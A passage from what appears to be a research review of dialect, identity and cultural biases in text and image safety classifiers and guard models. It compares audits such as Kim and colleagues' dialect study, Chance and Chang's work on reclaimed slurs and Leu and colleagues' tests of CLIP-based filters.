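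The two most affected dialects were AAE and Chicano English. In AAE, the filter flagged about 17 points more of the harmless prompts and about 16 points more of the harmful ones, an effect similar to lowering the threshold for AAE alone. In Chicano English, it flagged 28 points more of the harmless prompts but only 5 points more of the harmful ones. It was therefore worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones in Chicano English, and a separate threshold for that dialect would not fix this.

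LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts in every dialect except Indian English. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, but a filter is supposed to catch harmful prompts. Dialect speakers are disadvantaged when the filter flags harmless prompts, and LatentGuard's false positive rate roughly doubled for AAE and Singaporean English, though from a low base.

OpenAI's service produced almost no false positives in any variety, but it caught fewer harmful prompts in dialect. Its detection rate fell by 3.1 points for AAE and 4.6 for Jamaican English, or about 15% of what it caught in SAE. People who encounter harmful material in these dialects would be somewhat less protected. The service also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German (24.1% against 31.9%) and slightly fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic. Its detection rate is low even in SAE, partly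 because more than a third of the benchmark's "harmful" prompts involve cartoon characters, logos, political figures or political metaphors, which a general moderation service may not be meant to block.

### Dialect or unfamiliar spelling?

A filter might flag "sittin'" because it associates the spelling with a group of speakers, or because it handles any unusual string of letters badly. To separate these explanations, Kim and colleagues made a control version of each SAE prompt by adding random typing errors. A program substituted, deleted or swapped letters, adjusting the number of errors until the control's CLIP embedding was about as far from the SAE prompt's embedding as the dialect version's was. They repeated this with five sets of random errors and averaged the results.

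| Filter and prompts | Dialect | Change in flag rate with dialect | Change with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, harmless | Chicano | +28.2 points | −0.1 |
| DistilBERT, harmless | AAE | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | AAE | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | Jamaican | +2.7 | +5.2 |
| LatentGuard, harmful | AAE | +15.1 | −3.6 |
| OpenAI, harmful | AAE | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| OpenAI, harmful | Jamaican | −4.6 | −2.8 |

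Typing errors left the DistilBERT filter's false positive rate almost unchanged, so unfamiliar strings of letters can't explain why the rate rises for AAE and Chicano English. Kim and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the other two filters, but the evidence for those is mixed. Typing errors raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by most of the increase seen in AAE, and by more than the increase seen in Jamaican English. They also account for over half of the drop in how well OpenAI's service detects harmful prompts in Jamaican English.

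The control has two weaknesses. It matches distances in CLIP's embeddings, but the DistilBERT filter uses its own encoder, in which typing errors and dialect may move a prompt by different distances. Typing errors are also not a neutral baseline for harmful prompts, because they can destroy the words that make a prompt harmful, whereas a dialect usually keeps them. A few misspellings lowered one violent prompt's score on the DistilBERT filter from 0.77 to 0.13.

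Informal standard English might have been a more useful control. The harmless SAE prompts are terse lists of photography keywords, while the rewritten versions often read like casual speech, with phrases such as "and stuff" that white speakers of standard English also use. Since the filter's builder set out to catch "inappropriate and unprofessional" text, the filter may penalise informality in general. In that case, Chicano and AAE speakers would still be flagged more often for these prompts, but the cause would be a definition of harm that includes a casual tone.

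Native speakers also did not write or check the rewritten prompts. Kim and colleagues instead had a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate them back into SAE. An automated evaluator compared the translations with the originals and judged that 98.5% of the pairs had the same content. Agreement was lowest for harmless Chicano prompts, at 93.2%, but even if every remaining pair had changed meaning, that would account for only about 7 of the 28 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the check is weaker at showing whether the prompts sound natural. If GPT-5.4 had added stereotyped slang to a prompt, a good translator would probably have removed it when translating back into SAE.

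Other researchers have dealt with this problem by involving people. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score chatbot answers during training, on pairs that included both human-written and machine-generated AAE. The models matched human preferences about 4% less often on AAE texts. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) restricts its audit of language models to examples that annotators found natural. Neither study tested safety classifiers, but both methods would work for them.

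### Retraining the filter on the same encoder

To test what causes the penalty, Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained DistilBERT encoder, without the Reddit training, on their own prompts. They kept the number of training prompts fixed at about 4,150, nine tenths of the original 4,616, and varied only how many were in dialect. They kept all six versions of each prompt together in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier couldn't score well by remembering a paraphrase. They repeated every run with ten random seeds.

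Besides ordinary training, they tried two methods to make better use of the few dialect examples. Balanced sampling fills each small training batch with, on average, equal numbers of prompts from 12 groups (harmful and harmless prompts in each of six varieties), so the few dialect prompts recur often. GroupDRO does the same and also gives more weight to whichever group the classifier currently handles worst. In the table, the gap is the average absolute difference in false positive rate between SAE and the five dialects, shown with its standard deviation across seeds.

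| SAE share of training prompts | Method | Gap in false positive rate | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 11.47 ± 7.35 points | 68.17% |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 5.24 ± 6.80 | 84.58% |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 3.00 ± 5.56 | 90.79% |
| 99.5% | GroupDRO | 2.93 ± 5.92 | 91.50% |
| 99% | Ordinary | 0.12 ± 0.25 | 99.54% |
| 16.7% (all varieties equal) | Ordinary | 0.00 | 99.95% |

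The average gap was 11.47 points when the training data contained only SAE, and zero when it contained equal amounts of all six varieties. The gap almost disappeared even at 99% SAE, when the training set contained only about 42 prompts in dialect, or eight per dialect.

At 99.5% SAE, balanced sampling, rather than the extra weighting in GroupDRO, accounts for nearly all of the improvement from 5.24 to 2.93 points. With ten seeds and standard deviations of about 6 points, that 2.3-point improvement could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 11.47 and zero is much too large to be.

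The strong form of the bias transfer hypothesis fails for this classifier. Every run used the same pretrained encoder, yet changing 1% of the fine-tuning data removed nearly the whole disparity. The gap also varied widely between seeds, as it did for Baldini and colleagues, even though those runs shared both the encoder and the SAE-only data.

The experiment doesn't rule out the encoder as a source of the bias, though. The SAE-only training data contained no dialect, so neither mislabelled dialect prompts nor a skewed mix of examples could have taught the classifier to link dialect with harm. The classifier learned a boundary between harmful and harmless SAE prompts, and some harmless dialect prompts fell on the harmful side. Where they fell depended on how DistilBERT represents dialect and how fine-tuning changed those representations. This resembles the case in which RoBERTa's classifier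 called "gay" toxic without having seen the word in a labelled comment. Pretraining seems to determine how a classifier treats whatever the labelled data leave out, though a few labelled examples can override that default. Kim and colleagues would have had to swap the encoder too to measure how much the default matters.

The near-perfect accuracy calls for caution because a classifier could do well on this data by recognising the style of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.4 wrote those prompts to a template that asked for comma-separated keywords and photographic terms, while many of the harmful ones came from another source and are ordinary sentences. Rewriting a harmless prompt as casual speech would weaken the photographic style, but a harmful prompt would have no such style to lose. This would explain why the SAE-only classifier's errors on dialect were all false positives, with no gap in detection.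 If so, the classifier learned to separate two sources of text, and eight examples per dialect might not be enough for a filter that has to recognise harm.

The experiment also doesn't show why the published DistilBERT filter is biased. Its average gap across the five dialects, 11.7 points, is close to that of the SAE-only classifier, but the similarity may be a coincidence. The published filter was trained on Reddit posts, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how much dialect those posts contain or how it was labelled.

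*BanglaShield* (2026) provides better evidence that the coverage of the training data matters, although it concerns scripts instead of dialects. People write Bangla in its own script, in Latin letters, or mixed with English. A classifier trained only on romanised Bangla reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for each class) of 80.2 on romanised prompts but 44.7 on the native script. When trained on all three forms, it scored between 84.4 and 88.3 on each. The task was harder than the one Kim and colleagues set, and the classifier needed examples of each form to do well on all three.

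### Two safeguards that share an encoder

Kim and colleagues made one comparison in which the encoder was not fine-tuned. They added two safeguards to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. PromptGuard adds a learned sequence of vectors to the embedded prompt to steer the generator away from unsafe content. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the picture as it is generated, without changing the prompt. Neither is a classifier, but both can spoil harmless pictures. They counted a picture as spoiled if the safeguard greatly reduced its match to the SAE prompt, as measured by CLIP.

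PromptGuard spoiled 20% of the harmless pictures for SAE prompts and 40% to 50% for dialect prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion spoiled fewer than 1% in every variety. Both use the same encoder, so most of PromptGuard's disparity must come from how it uses the embeddings. However, both safeguards suppressed more for harmful Jamaican prompts than for harmful SAE prompts. Kim and colleagues think the shared encoder is the most likely cause, because it may place the Jamaican prompts in an unusual region of the embedding space. The measure of spoiling is crude, since a change of style or layout can also lower the match.

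### Tweets by real speakers

Natural text avoids the problem of invented dialect but makes causes harder to isolate. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one BERT classifier on the Davidson collection and another on the Founta collection. They ran both on 50,000 tweets that the Blodgett model rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. The Davidson classifier labelled 29% of the tweets offensive or hateful, and the Founta classifier labelled 25% abusive or hateful.

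To test the effect of word choice, they replaced swear words with milder words of similar meaning in about 6,000 of the tweets.

| Classifier | Label | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta | Hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

The replacement had a large effect, especially on the "hateful" label, but the classifiers still flagged more than half of the edited tweets. Imperfect editing may explain some of these flags. In a sample of 50, Harris and colleagues found that the method had removed every swear word and kept the meaning in 78%. Some of the tweets may also have been abusive regardless of their wording.

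Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues searched for words and phrases typical of four kinds of AAE grammar, such as "finna" (about to) and the habitual "be" in "he be working". The Davidson classifier labeled between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each category offensive, compared with 28% of all the tweets. But all the tweets were probably AAE, so the comparison doesn't show whether the classifier would label tweets with these markers offensive more often than the same sentences in SAE.

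The smallest category, which included double negatives, had only 138 tweets. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that double negatives like "ain't nobody" most strongly triggered a preference for standard English in large language models. Predicting the next words is a different task from scoring toxicity, so the results don't contradict each other, but classifiers should be tested on a larger sample of double negatives.

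### Film reviews and interviews

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) studied 500 tweets, along with transcripts of YouTube film reviews and of interviews with African American and white speakers. They scored these texts with several tools, including Perspective and two versions of Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. For each text, they also counted expressions listed in a dictionary of African American speech.

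The top fifth of tweets with at least one of these expressions scored at least 0.55 or so on Perspective, compared with at least 0.25 for the top fifth of tweets without any. The expressions still predicted higher scores from Perspective and the standard version of Detoxify after the researchers controlled for swearing, sexual words and grammar. The effect was about a quarter as large as that of swearing for Perspective, and about a fifth as large for Detoxify. For a version of Detoxify designed to be less biased, the effect was not significant on tweets but was significant on the reviews and interviews.

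Resende and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the utterances that contained swear words and found no significant difference. This result can be consistent with that of Harris and colleagues because the two teams asked different questions. Harris and colleagues edited only tweets that contained swear words, where the effect should be greatest, while Resende and colleagues compared whole collections. Swearing can be a strong cue for individual texts without explaining the overall pattern in a collection.

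In another test, the researchers looked for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. Among 243 such pairs from the interviews, the sentence with the worse score contained more of the expressions in 77% of pairs and fewer in 12%. For the film reviews, the figures were 48% and 37%. These pairs are less closely matched than rewritten prompts, because the researchers counted two sentences as similar if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.5. The results also combine scores from toxicity tools with scores from tools that measure only positive or negative sentiment.

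The dictionary is a poor measure of dialect in the interviews. African American speakers used an average of 434 listed expressions per interview, compared with 480 for white speakers from Ohio. Many entries are presumably ordinary words with an additional meaning in AAE, and a program that counts words can't detect when that meaning is intended. The interview results therefore show that certain expressions are associated with higher scores, but they are weak evidence about whether the tools treat African American speakers worse.

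### Why a higher score is not yet a false positive

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, compared 10,000 AAE tweets with 10,000 SAE tweets, again chosen with the Blodgett model. The classifier was toxic-bert, a version of BERT fine-tuned on Jigsaw's toxicity data. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for SAE, which Ghimire reports as 1.8 times higher. The average "identity hate" score was nearly nine times higher for AAE, but still only 0.046.

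A higher average score doesn't necessarily mean more flagged posts. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so under most ordinary thresholds the filter would let more than half of the AAE tweets through. Much of the difference in averages comes from a minority of tweets with high scores. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, LatentGuard gave harmless Chicano prompts higher average scores than their SAE counterparts, but its false positive rate for them was about 1 percentage point lower, so most of the increase must have been below the threshold.

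A flagged post is also a false positive only if it is harmless. Ghimire plotted false positive rates at different thresholds, and AAE tweets had the higher rate at all but the extreme ones. But Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless, while acknowledging that this is not quite true. A difference in how often each group's tweets are abusive could explain part of the gap, as with the Twitter classifiers that Davidson and colleagues tested. The same problem affects the flag rates reported by Harris and colleagues, who had no hate speech labels for their AAE tweets.

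In a paired audit, the dialect version of a harmless text can be labelled harmless because the original is. The audit can show that changing the wording changes the classifier's decision, but not how often speakers use that wording or how many real posts a filter removes. Natural text can show how often a filter flags harmless posts on a platform, provided that people who know the dialect judge which posts are harmless. Without those judgements, the studies of natural text support the paired audit's finding that African American English (AAE) gets higher scores, but they can't provide a false positive rate.

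### Dialect in newer guard models

Some of these results will soon be impossible to repeat because Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate.

Guard models are among the likely replacements for classifiers built on pretrained encoders. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested several on 300 short texts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. About half of the texts were tweets, and most of the others came from DynaHate, a collection whose contributors wrote entries to fool a hate speech classifier. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. WildGuard, an open guard model, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every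 derogatory one. The systems agreed least with the annotators on the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where agreement was mostly no better than chance.

A model that sees only the text cannot avoid part of this failure. The annotators judged each text assuming that its author belonged to the group, but the guard models did not have this information. WildGuard's designers also built it for chatbot requests, not social media posts. Even so, a filter that flags every use of a word will silence the people who use it among themselves.

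Chance and Chang added a sentence to the instructions for ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed texts, but it also fell by an average of 0.06 for derogatory ones. Some of the gain therefore came from leniency towards both, which risks letting more real abuse through.

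For Singaporean English, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, tested 13 moderation systems on 1,341 texts. The F1 scores ranged widely.

| System | F1 on Singaporean English |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 |
| Perspective | 37.8 |

Chua and colleagues stress that WildGuard's F1 falls from 86.1 on standard English benchmarks to 47.3 on theirs. But the 47.3 averages Singaporean English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and WildGuard scored only 2.3 on Tamil. On Singaporean English alone, the fall is about 7 points. Even that may not be due to dialect, because the texts have no SAE counterparts and the researchers generated some of them to fool existing filters, including Llama Guard 3. F1 also doesn't separate false positives from missed harm. In one false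 positive that Chua and colleagues describe, most of the systems treated a local expression of frustration about jumping onto the train tracks as a serious risk of self-harm.

*LionGuard 2* (2025) suggests that general-purpose embeddings contain much of what a local filter needs. Its developers trained a compact head on top of pretrained multilingual embeddings for Singapore's mix of languages. Across 17 datasets, some local and some in general English, the filter had a higher F1 than the commercial and open systems they compared it with. As in the retraining experiment, suitable training examples made up for much that pretraining was not designed to provide.

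## Audits of text classifiers across identities and cultures

A filter can fail in a new country because people there write about different groups, write differently, or define harm differently. Audits tend to call all three "culture", but the encoder plays a different part in each. The encoder may have learned associations with the words that a text uses to mention a group. Often nothing in the text indicates the writer's identity. The norms that define harm aren't in the text, so a classifier gets them from its labels or, in a guard model, partly from a written policy.

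### The groups a text mentions

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran seven systems on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Four were filters for pretraining data: the Hatebase list of slurs, the word list that C4's builders used, a small toxicity classifier from the Dolma dataset, and HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The other three were guard models of about 8 billion parameters each. The choice of filters drew on *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 papers.

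The researchers found mentions of gender and origin by searching for words such as nationalities and by looking up named people in Wikidata. A sentence could therefore count as mentioning Central America only because it named someone born in Mexico, which the United Nations places in that region. The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mention each group.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
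|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

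All three guard models flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the Central American sentences but only 26.2% of those about other regions. (Qwen3Guard's rates are high partly because they include its middle category, "controversial".)

According to Stranisci and colleagues, these rates come from sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Among 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents, the guard models classified only 1.5% to 4.2% as unsafe. The published figures don't quite fit this description, since the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%, and they should total at least 100% if every sentence had been flagged. But the sample clearly contains far more suspect text than the web as a whole, so the 95.9% doesn't mean that Llama Guard would block nearly everything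 about Central America.

The C4 word list, which consists largely of sexual terms, accounts for much of that figure. It flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences for containing a listed word. Pornography or escort advertising that describes women by nationality would produce this pattern, though the researchers don't identify a cause. They also don't report the number of sentences. The 0.2% rate for Hatebase implies at least 400, but most of them could have come from a few websites.

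The other regions follow the same pattern. Across the ten regions in the analysis, the word list's published rates correlate at 0.92 with Llama Guard's and at 0.93 with Qwen3Guard's, and both correlations are still about 0.9 without Central America. Much of the difference between regions therefore seems to reflect how often their sentences contain sexual words.

The gender gap may also come from the surrounding text rather than the mention itself. The word list, which has no encoder, flagged transgender mentions 1.6 times as often as cisgender ones, about the same ratio as the guard models. If web pages mention transgender people disproportionately in pornography, a guard model that treated all sexual text alike would still flag transgender mentions more often. Testing whether the mention itself matters would require comparing sentences mentioning transgender people with sentences mentioning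 cisgender people, where all contain a listed word or all lack one, and the researchers report no such comparison.

The guard models don't simply follow the list, however. It flagged 66.9% of sentences that mention non-binary people, compared with 47.3% for men, but Llama Guard flagged 18.9% and 19.4%, and MD-Judge 23.8% and 31.3%. (The paper's text says that Llama Guard's rate was higher for non-binary people than for men, but its detailed results show otherwise.)

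### What the annotators would have kept

Nobody labelled the full set of sentences, so none of these rates is a false positive rate. Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 of them and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged.

These percentages probably overstate the problem. The sample deliberately included extra cases where the filters and guard models disagreed, so it probably under-represented the clearest cases of harm. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, while a guard model checks whether a message breaks a policy.

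The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If they removed sentences about equally often, these figures imply that both removed about 9% of the sample and only one removed another 15%. The researchers don't say how they counted split votes, so the share that the students "would keep" could be either 91% or 76% of the whole sample.

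Their reasons show how hard the decisions were. They marked one group of texts about sex work for removal because it treated people as commodities, but kept another because removing it would make sex workers less visible. Two careful readers would probably have kept most of the flagged sentences in this sample, but the 91.3% figure shouldn't be treated as the guard models' error rate on web text.

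### Who is writing

The same text can be harmful or not depending on who wrote it. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) made 109 templates from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and filled each one with different slurs for LGBTQ+ people. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged the resulting texts, two per text. They considered 15.5% of the texts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur refers to, and 82.4% if not.

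A classifier that sees only the text must give it the same score for both kinds of author. If the annotators are right, the classifier will misjudge roughly two thirds of these texts for one kind of author or the other, however good its encoder is.

The study tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models from 2023. Given only the text and a definition of harm, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the texts that would be harmful if a member of the group wrote them, but only 18% of the texts it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 80% of the harmless texts. Detoxify's results are harder to interpret because Dorn and colleagues built the templates from tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic.

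When the prompt said that the author belonged to the group, the share of Llama 2's flags that were correct went from 19% to 18%. It rose to 40% when the prompt also included four worked examples with explanations. Missing information is therefore only part of the problem, since a model may also fail to use the information in its prompt.

Dorn and colleagues report that the models performed worst on texts that clearly came from a member of the group, such as one that refers to the group as "us". No model had an F1 above 0.24 on these texts. But F1 tends to be low when harmful texts are rare, and the recall figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 of the 464 texts were harmful. GPT-3.5's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless texts in this subset, compared with about 80% overall. The clues to the writer's identity therefore seem to have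 helped a little, though the error rate was still very high.

These are old models, and the study is small.

### Whose norms define harm

People may disagree about whether a text is hateful even when they know equally little about its author. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label 1,580 English posts. Five people in each country labelled each post, and the majority decided that country's label. The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Labels from Australia and Britain matched most often (83.7%), and those from Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

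Differences between countries account for only a small part of this disagreement. When Lee and colleagues formed random groups of five from all 25 people who had labelled a post, two such groups agreed 81% of the time on average. Pairs of countries agreed 78.8% of the time on average, only about 2 points less. For Singapore and South Africa the difference was 7 points, far more than chance would produce. However, the researchers recruited annotators through one platform in Singapore, another in the United States and a third in the other three countries, so some of the national differences may be due to the platforms.

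A classifier's measured accuracy depends partly on whose labels it is tested against. A version of GPT-4 from late 2023 matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean labels on 74.7%. On posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, the model still matched 95.3% of the American labels but only 87.1% of the Singaporean ones, so noisier labelling in Singapore can't fully explain the gap. When the model was asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", its match with the Singaporean labels fell slightly to 73.3%.

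Local norms also determine which words count as insults. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) ran Perspective on 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico. For each country, they identified words that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective scored as toxic, then substituted them for "person" in 33 simple sentences. Perspective scored "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" at 0.17. It scored a sentence containing a common Hindi obscenity at 0.10, and the same sentence with the English equivalent at 0.97.

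People in each country then rated the words. Indian raters found words that raised Perspective's scores, such as "Muslim" and "feminist", no more offensive than words that hardly affected the scores. But Nigerian raters found a similar group of words more offensive than the researchers had expected. An outside auditor could therefore mistake a local judgement for a classifier error.

### Retraining without the words

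Ghosh and colleagues didn't have Perspective's training data, so they studied possible causes by fine-tuning DistilBERT on public news comments. They chose 120 words that their method had identified as sources of bias and measured how often a harmless comment containing one of them scored higher than a harmless comment without it. This happened about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased classifier. When they deleted every comment containing any of the words and fine-tuned DistilBERT again, it happened 76% of the time.

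Labels attached to these words can't explain the bias that remained, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model is probably responsible. But the head could still have learned to penalise related words in the remaining comments, and the encoder could have extended that penalty to the deleted words, as with RoBERTa and "gay". Ghosh and colleagues didn't try a different encoder or one without pretraining, so they can't say how much the encoder and the head each contributed.

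They also further fine-tuned the original classifier on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word. This lowered the figure only to 74%, whereas eight examples per dialect removed nearly all of the disparity in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues set an easier task. Another is that the 120 words include real insults such as "moron", which ought to raise a comment's score. But the bias was just as persistent for the group of words that included religions and nationalities.

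### Why closed services hide the cause

Researchers can't retrain a commercial service. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. The table compares the services' errors on ToxiGen, which consists largely of machine-written hate without slurs, and Civil Comments, where the hate is more explicit.

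| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

The errors also varied by group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Hartmann and colleagues tested the effect of the group itself by swapping identity words in otherwise identical sentences. Words for LGBTQ+ people raised the scores of every service, and "gay" raised them by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latin American people usually lowered the scores slightly, so the services may be more likely to miss hate against them.

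The researchers also hid one word at a time to estimate how much each contributed to a score. Words such as "gay" and "Jews" contributed heavily to false positives, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to missed hate speech. This shows which words affect a service's scores but not where the effect comes from, because a classifier trained on skewed labels without any pretraining could give the same results, as the early classifiers did with identity terms.

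In the two-coordinate example, the gap in average scores between groups was w · δ. An auditor who sees only scores can estimate that product, but not the encoder's part (δ) or the head's part (w) separately. If a provider switched to an encoder that doubled δ and halved the head's weights, the gap would stay the same. A real service may also combine several models with word lists and other rules, and Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose which models they used. To find the cause of a gap, researchers would need access to the embeddings, or at least permission to train a new head on the same encoder.

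Outsiders can examine the threshold more easily, because the services return scores. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but its AUC was 0.83, so it usually ranked hateful texts above harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts. Google's AUC was only 0.65, so no threshold would have made its service accurate.

### Words or conduct?

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that filters both wrongly flag posts and miss abuse because they judge a message by its vocabulary and surface form instead of by what it does. For example, "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is dangerous when an adult stranger sends it to a child, but harmless when an older sister sends it while planning a surprise. They expect conduct to be a better target than wording across languages, because people ask for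 secrecy or demand money in every language.

They tested the second half of their title on five open systems in eleven languages, using short test cases that native speakers had written or checked. The harmful cases express hate without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless ones look hateful because, for example, they quote a hateful statement to condemn it. The AUC measures how well a system ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. The table uses balanced accuracy for the word list, which gives no scores, and for the native speakers. Chance is 0.5 on both measures.

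| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | English AUC | Arabic AUC | Romanised Hindi AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| XLM-RoBERTa classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
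| Native speakers | – | – | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The systems did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still classify largely by form. That is fair for the word list and probably for the XLM-RoBERTa classifier, the only one of the five built on a BERT-type pretrained encoder, but it is less convincing for the larger guard models. The test puts the suspicious words in the harmless cases, so a system that relied on vocabulary alone should score near or below 0.5. An AUC of 0.84 or 0.87 therefore suggests that the model uses much more than vocabulary. Falling short of native speakers shows only that it interprets the cases less well than they do.

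The other audits support a weaker version of the argument. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, the choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements but at least 19% of the variation in the language models' scores when the prompt gave no information about the author. The commercial services' outputs for "gay" and "lucky" are also consistent with this version. However, all three guard models in the Common Crawl audit flagged an advertisement for webcam performers that none of the four filters had caught, so they can detect sexual content without a listed word.

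The claim that judging conduct would be fairer remains untested, as Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge. All three have ties to a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, though they tested none of its products. Judging conduct also wouldn't settle whose norms apply. Annotators in five countries disagreed about many posts even though they could all read them in full, often because they understood sarcasm differently or held different views on a divisive subject.

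Across nine of the languages, the average AUC was 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for the large one, but the large one did hardly any better in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters. If Alibaba trained both sizes on the same labelled examples, most of the gain came from the larger pretrained model, which hardly helped in the two languages where the classifier most needed to improve. An audit of false positives alone would have missed the problem in romanised Hindi, where the large version flagged a smaller share of harmless cases (19.9%) than in any other language but also missed 77.1% of the hate.

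## Audits of image classifiers built on CLIP

Image filters make it easier to separate the encoder's effects from those of the rest of the classifier, because many of them keep CLIP frozen. CLIP's developers acknowledge in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that it learned many social biases from unfiltered pairs of images and captions. If the encoder mostly determines how unequal a filter's errors are, two filters that use the same frozen encoder should have similar disparities. Leu and colleagues tested two such filters and a third that doesn't use CLIP, and found very different disparities in the two CLIP filters.

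### Three filters on harmless photographs

The two CLIP filters are LAION's three-layer head and Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which compares images with stored concepts. Both use a large version of CLIP called ViT-L/14 as their encoder. The third filter is a convolutional network trained on images collected with a scraping tool. It gives separate scores for pornography, "sexy" pictures, neutral pictures and two kinds of drawing. Leu and colleagues counted an image as flagged only if the pornography score exceeded 0.7.

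Leu and colleagues ran the filters on 11,106 photographs from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a dataset gathered automatically from the web, and 11,628 from MSCOCO, a dataset for training image recognition and captioning models. Annotators had recorded the perceived gender of the people in each picture. The researchers used only pictures in which everyone was perceived as the same gender, and treated all of these pictures as harmless.

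| Filter | GCC: women flagged | GCC: men flagged | MSCOCO: women flagged | MSCOCO: men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's head on CLIP | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
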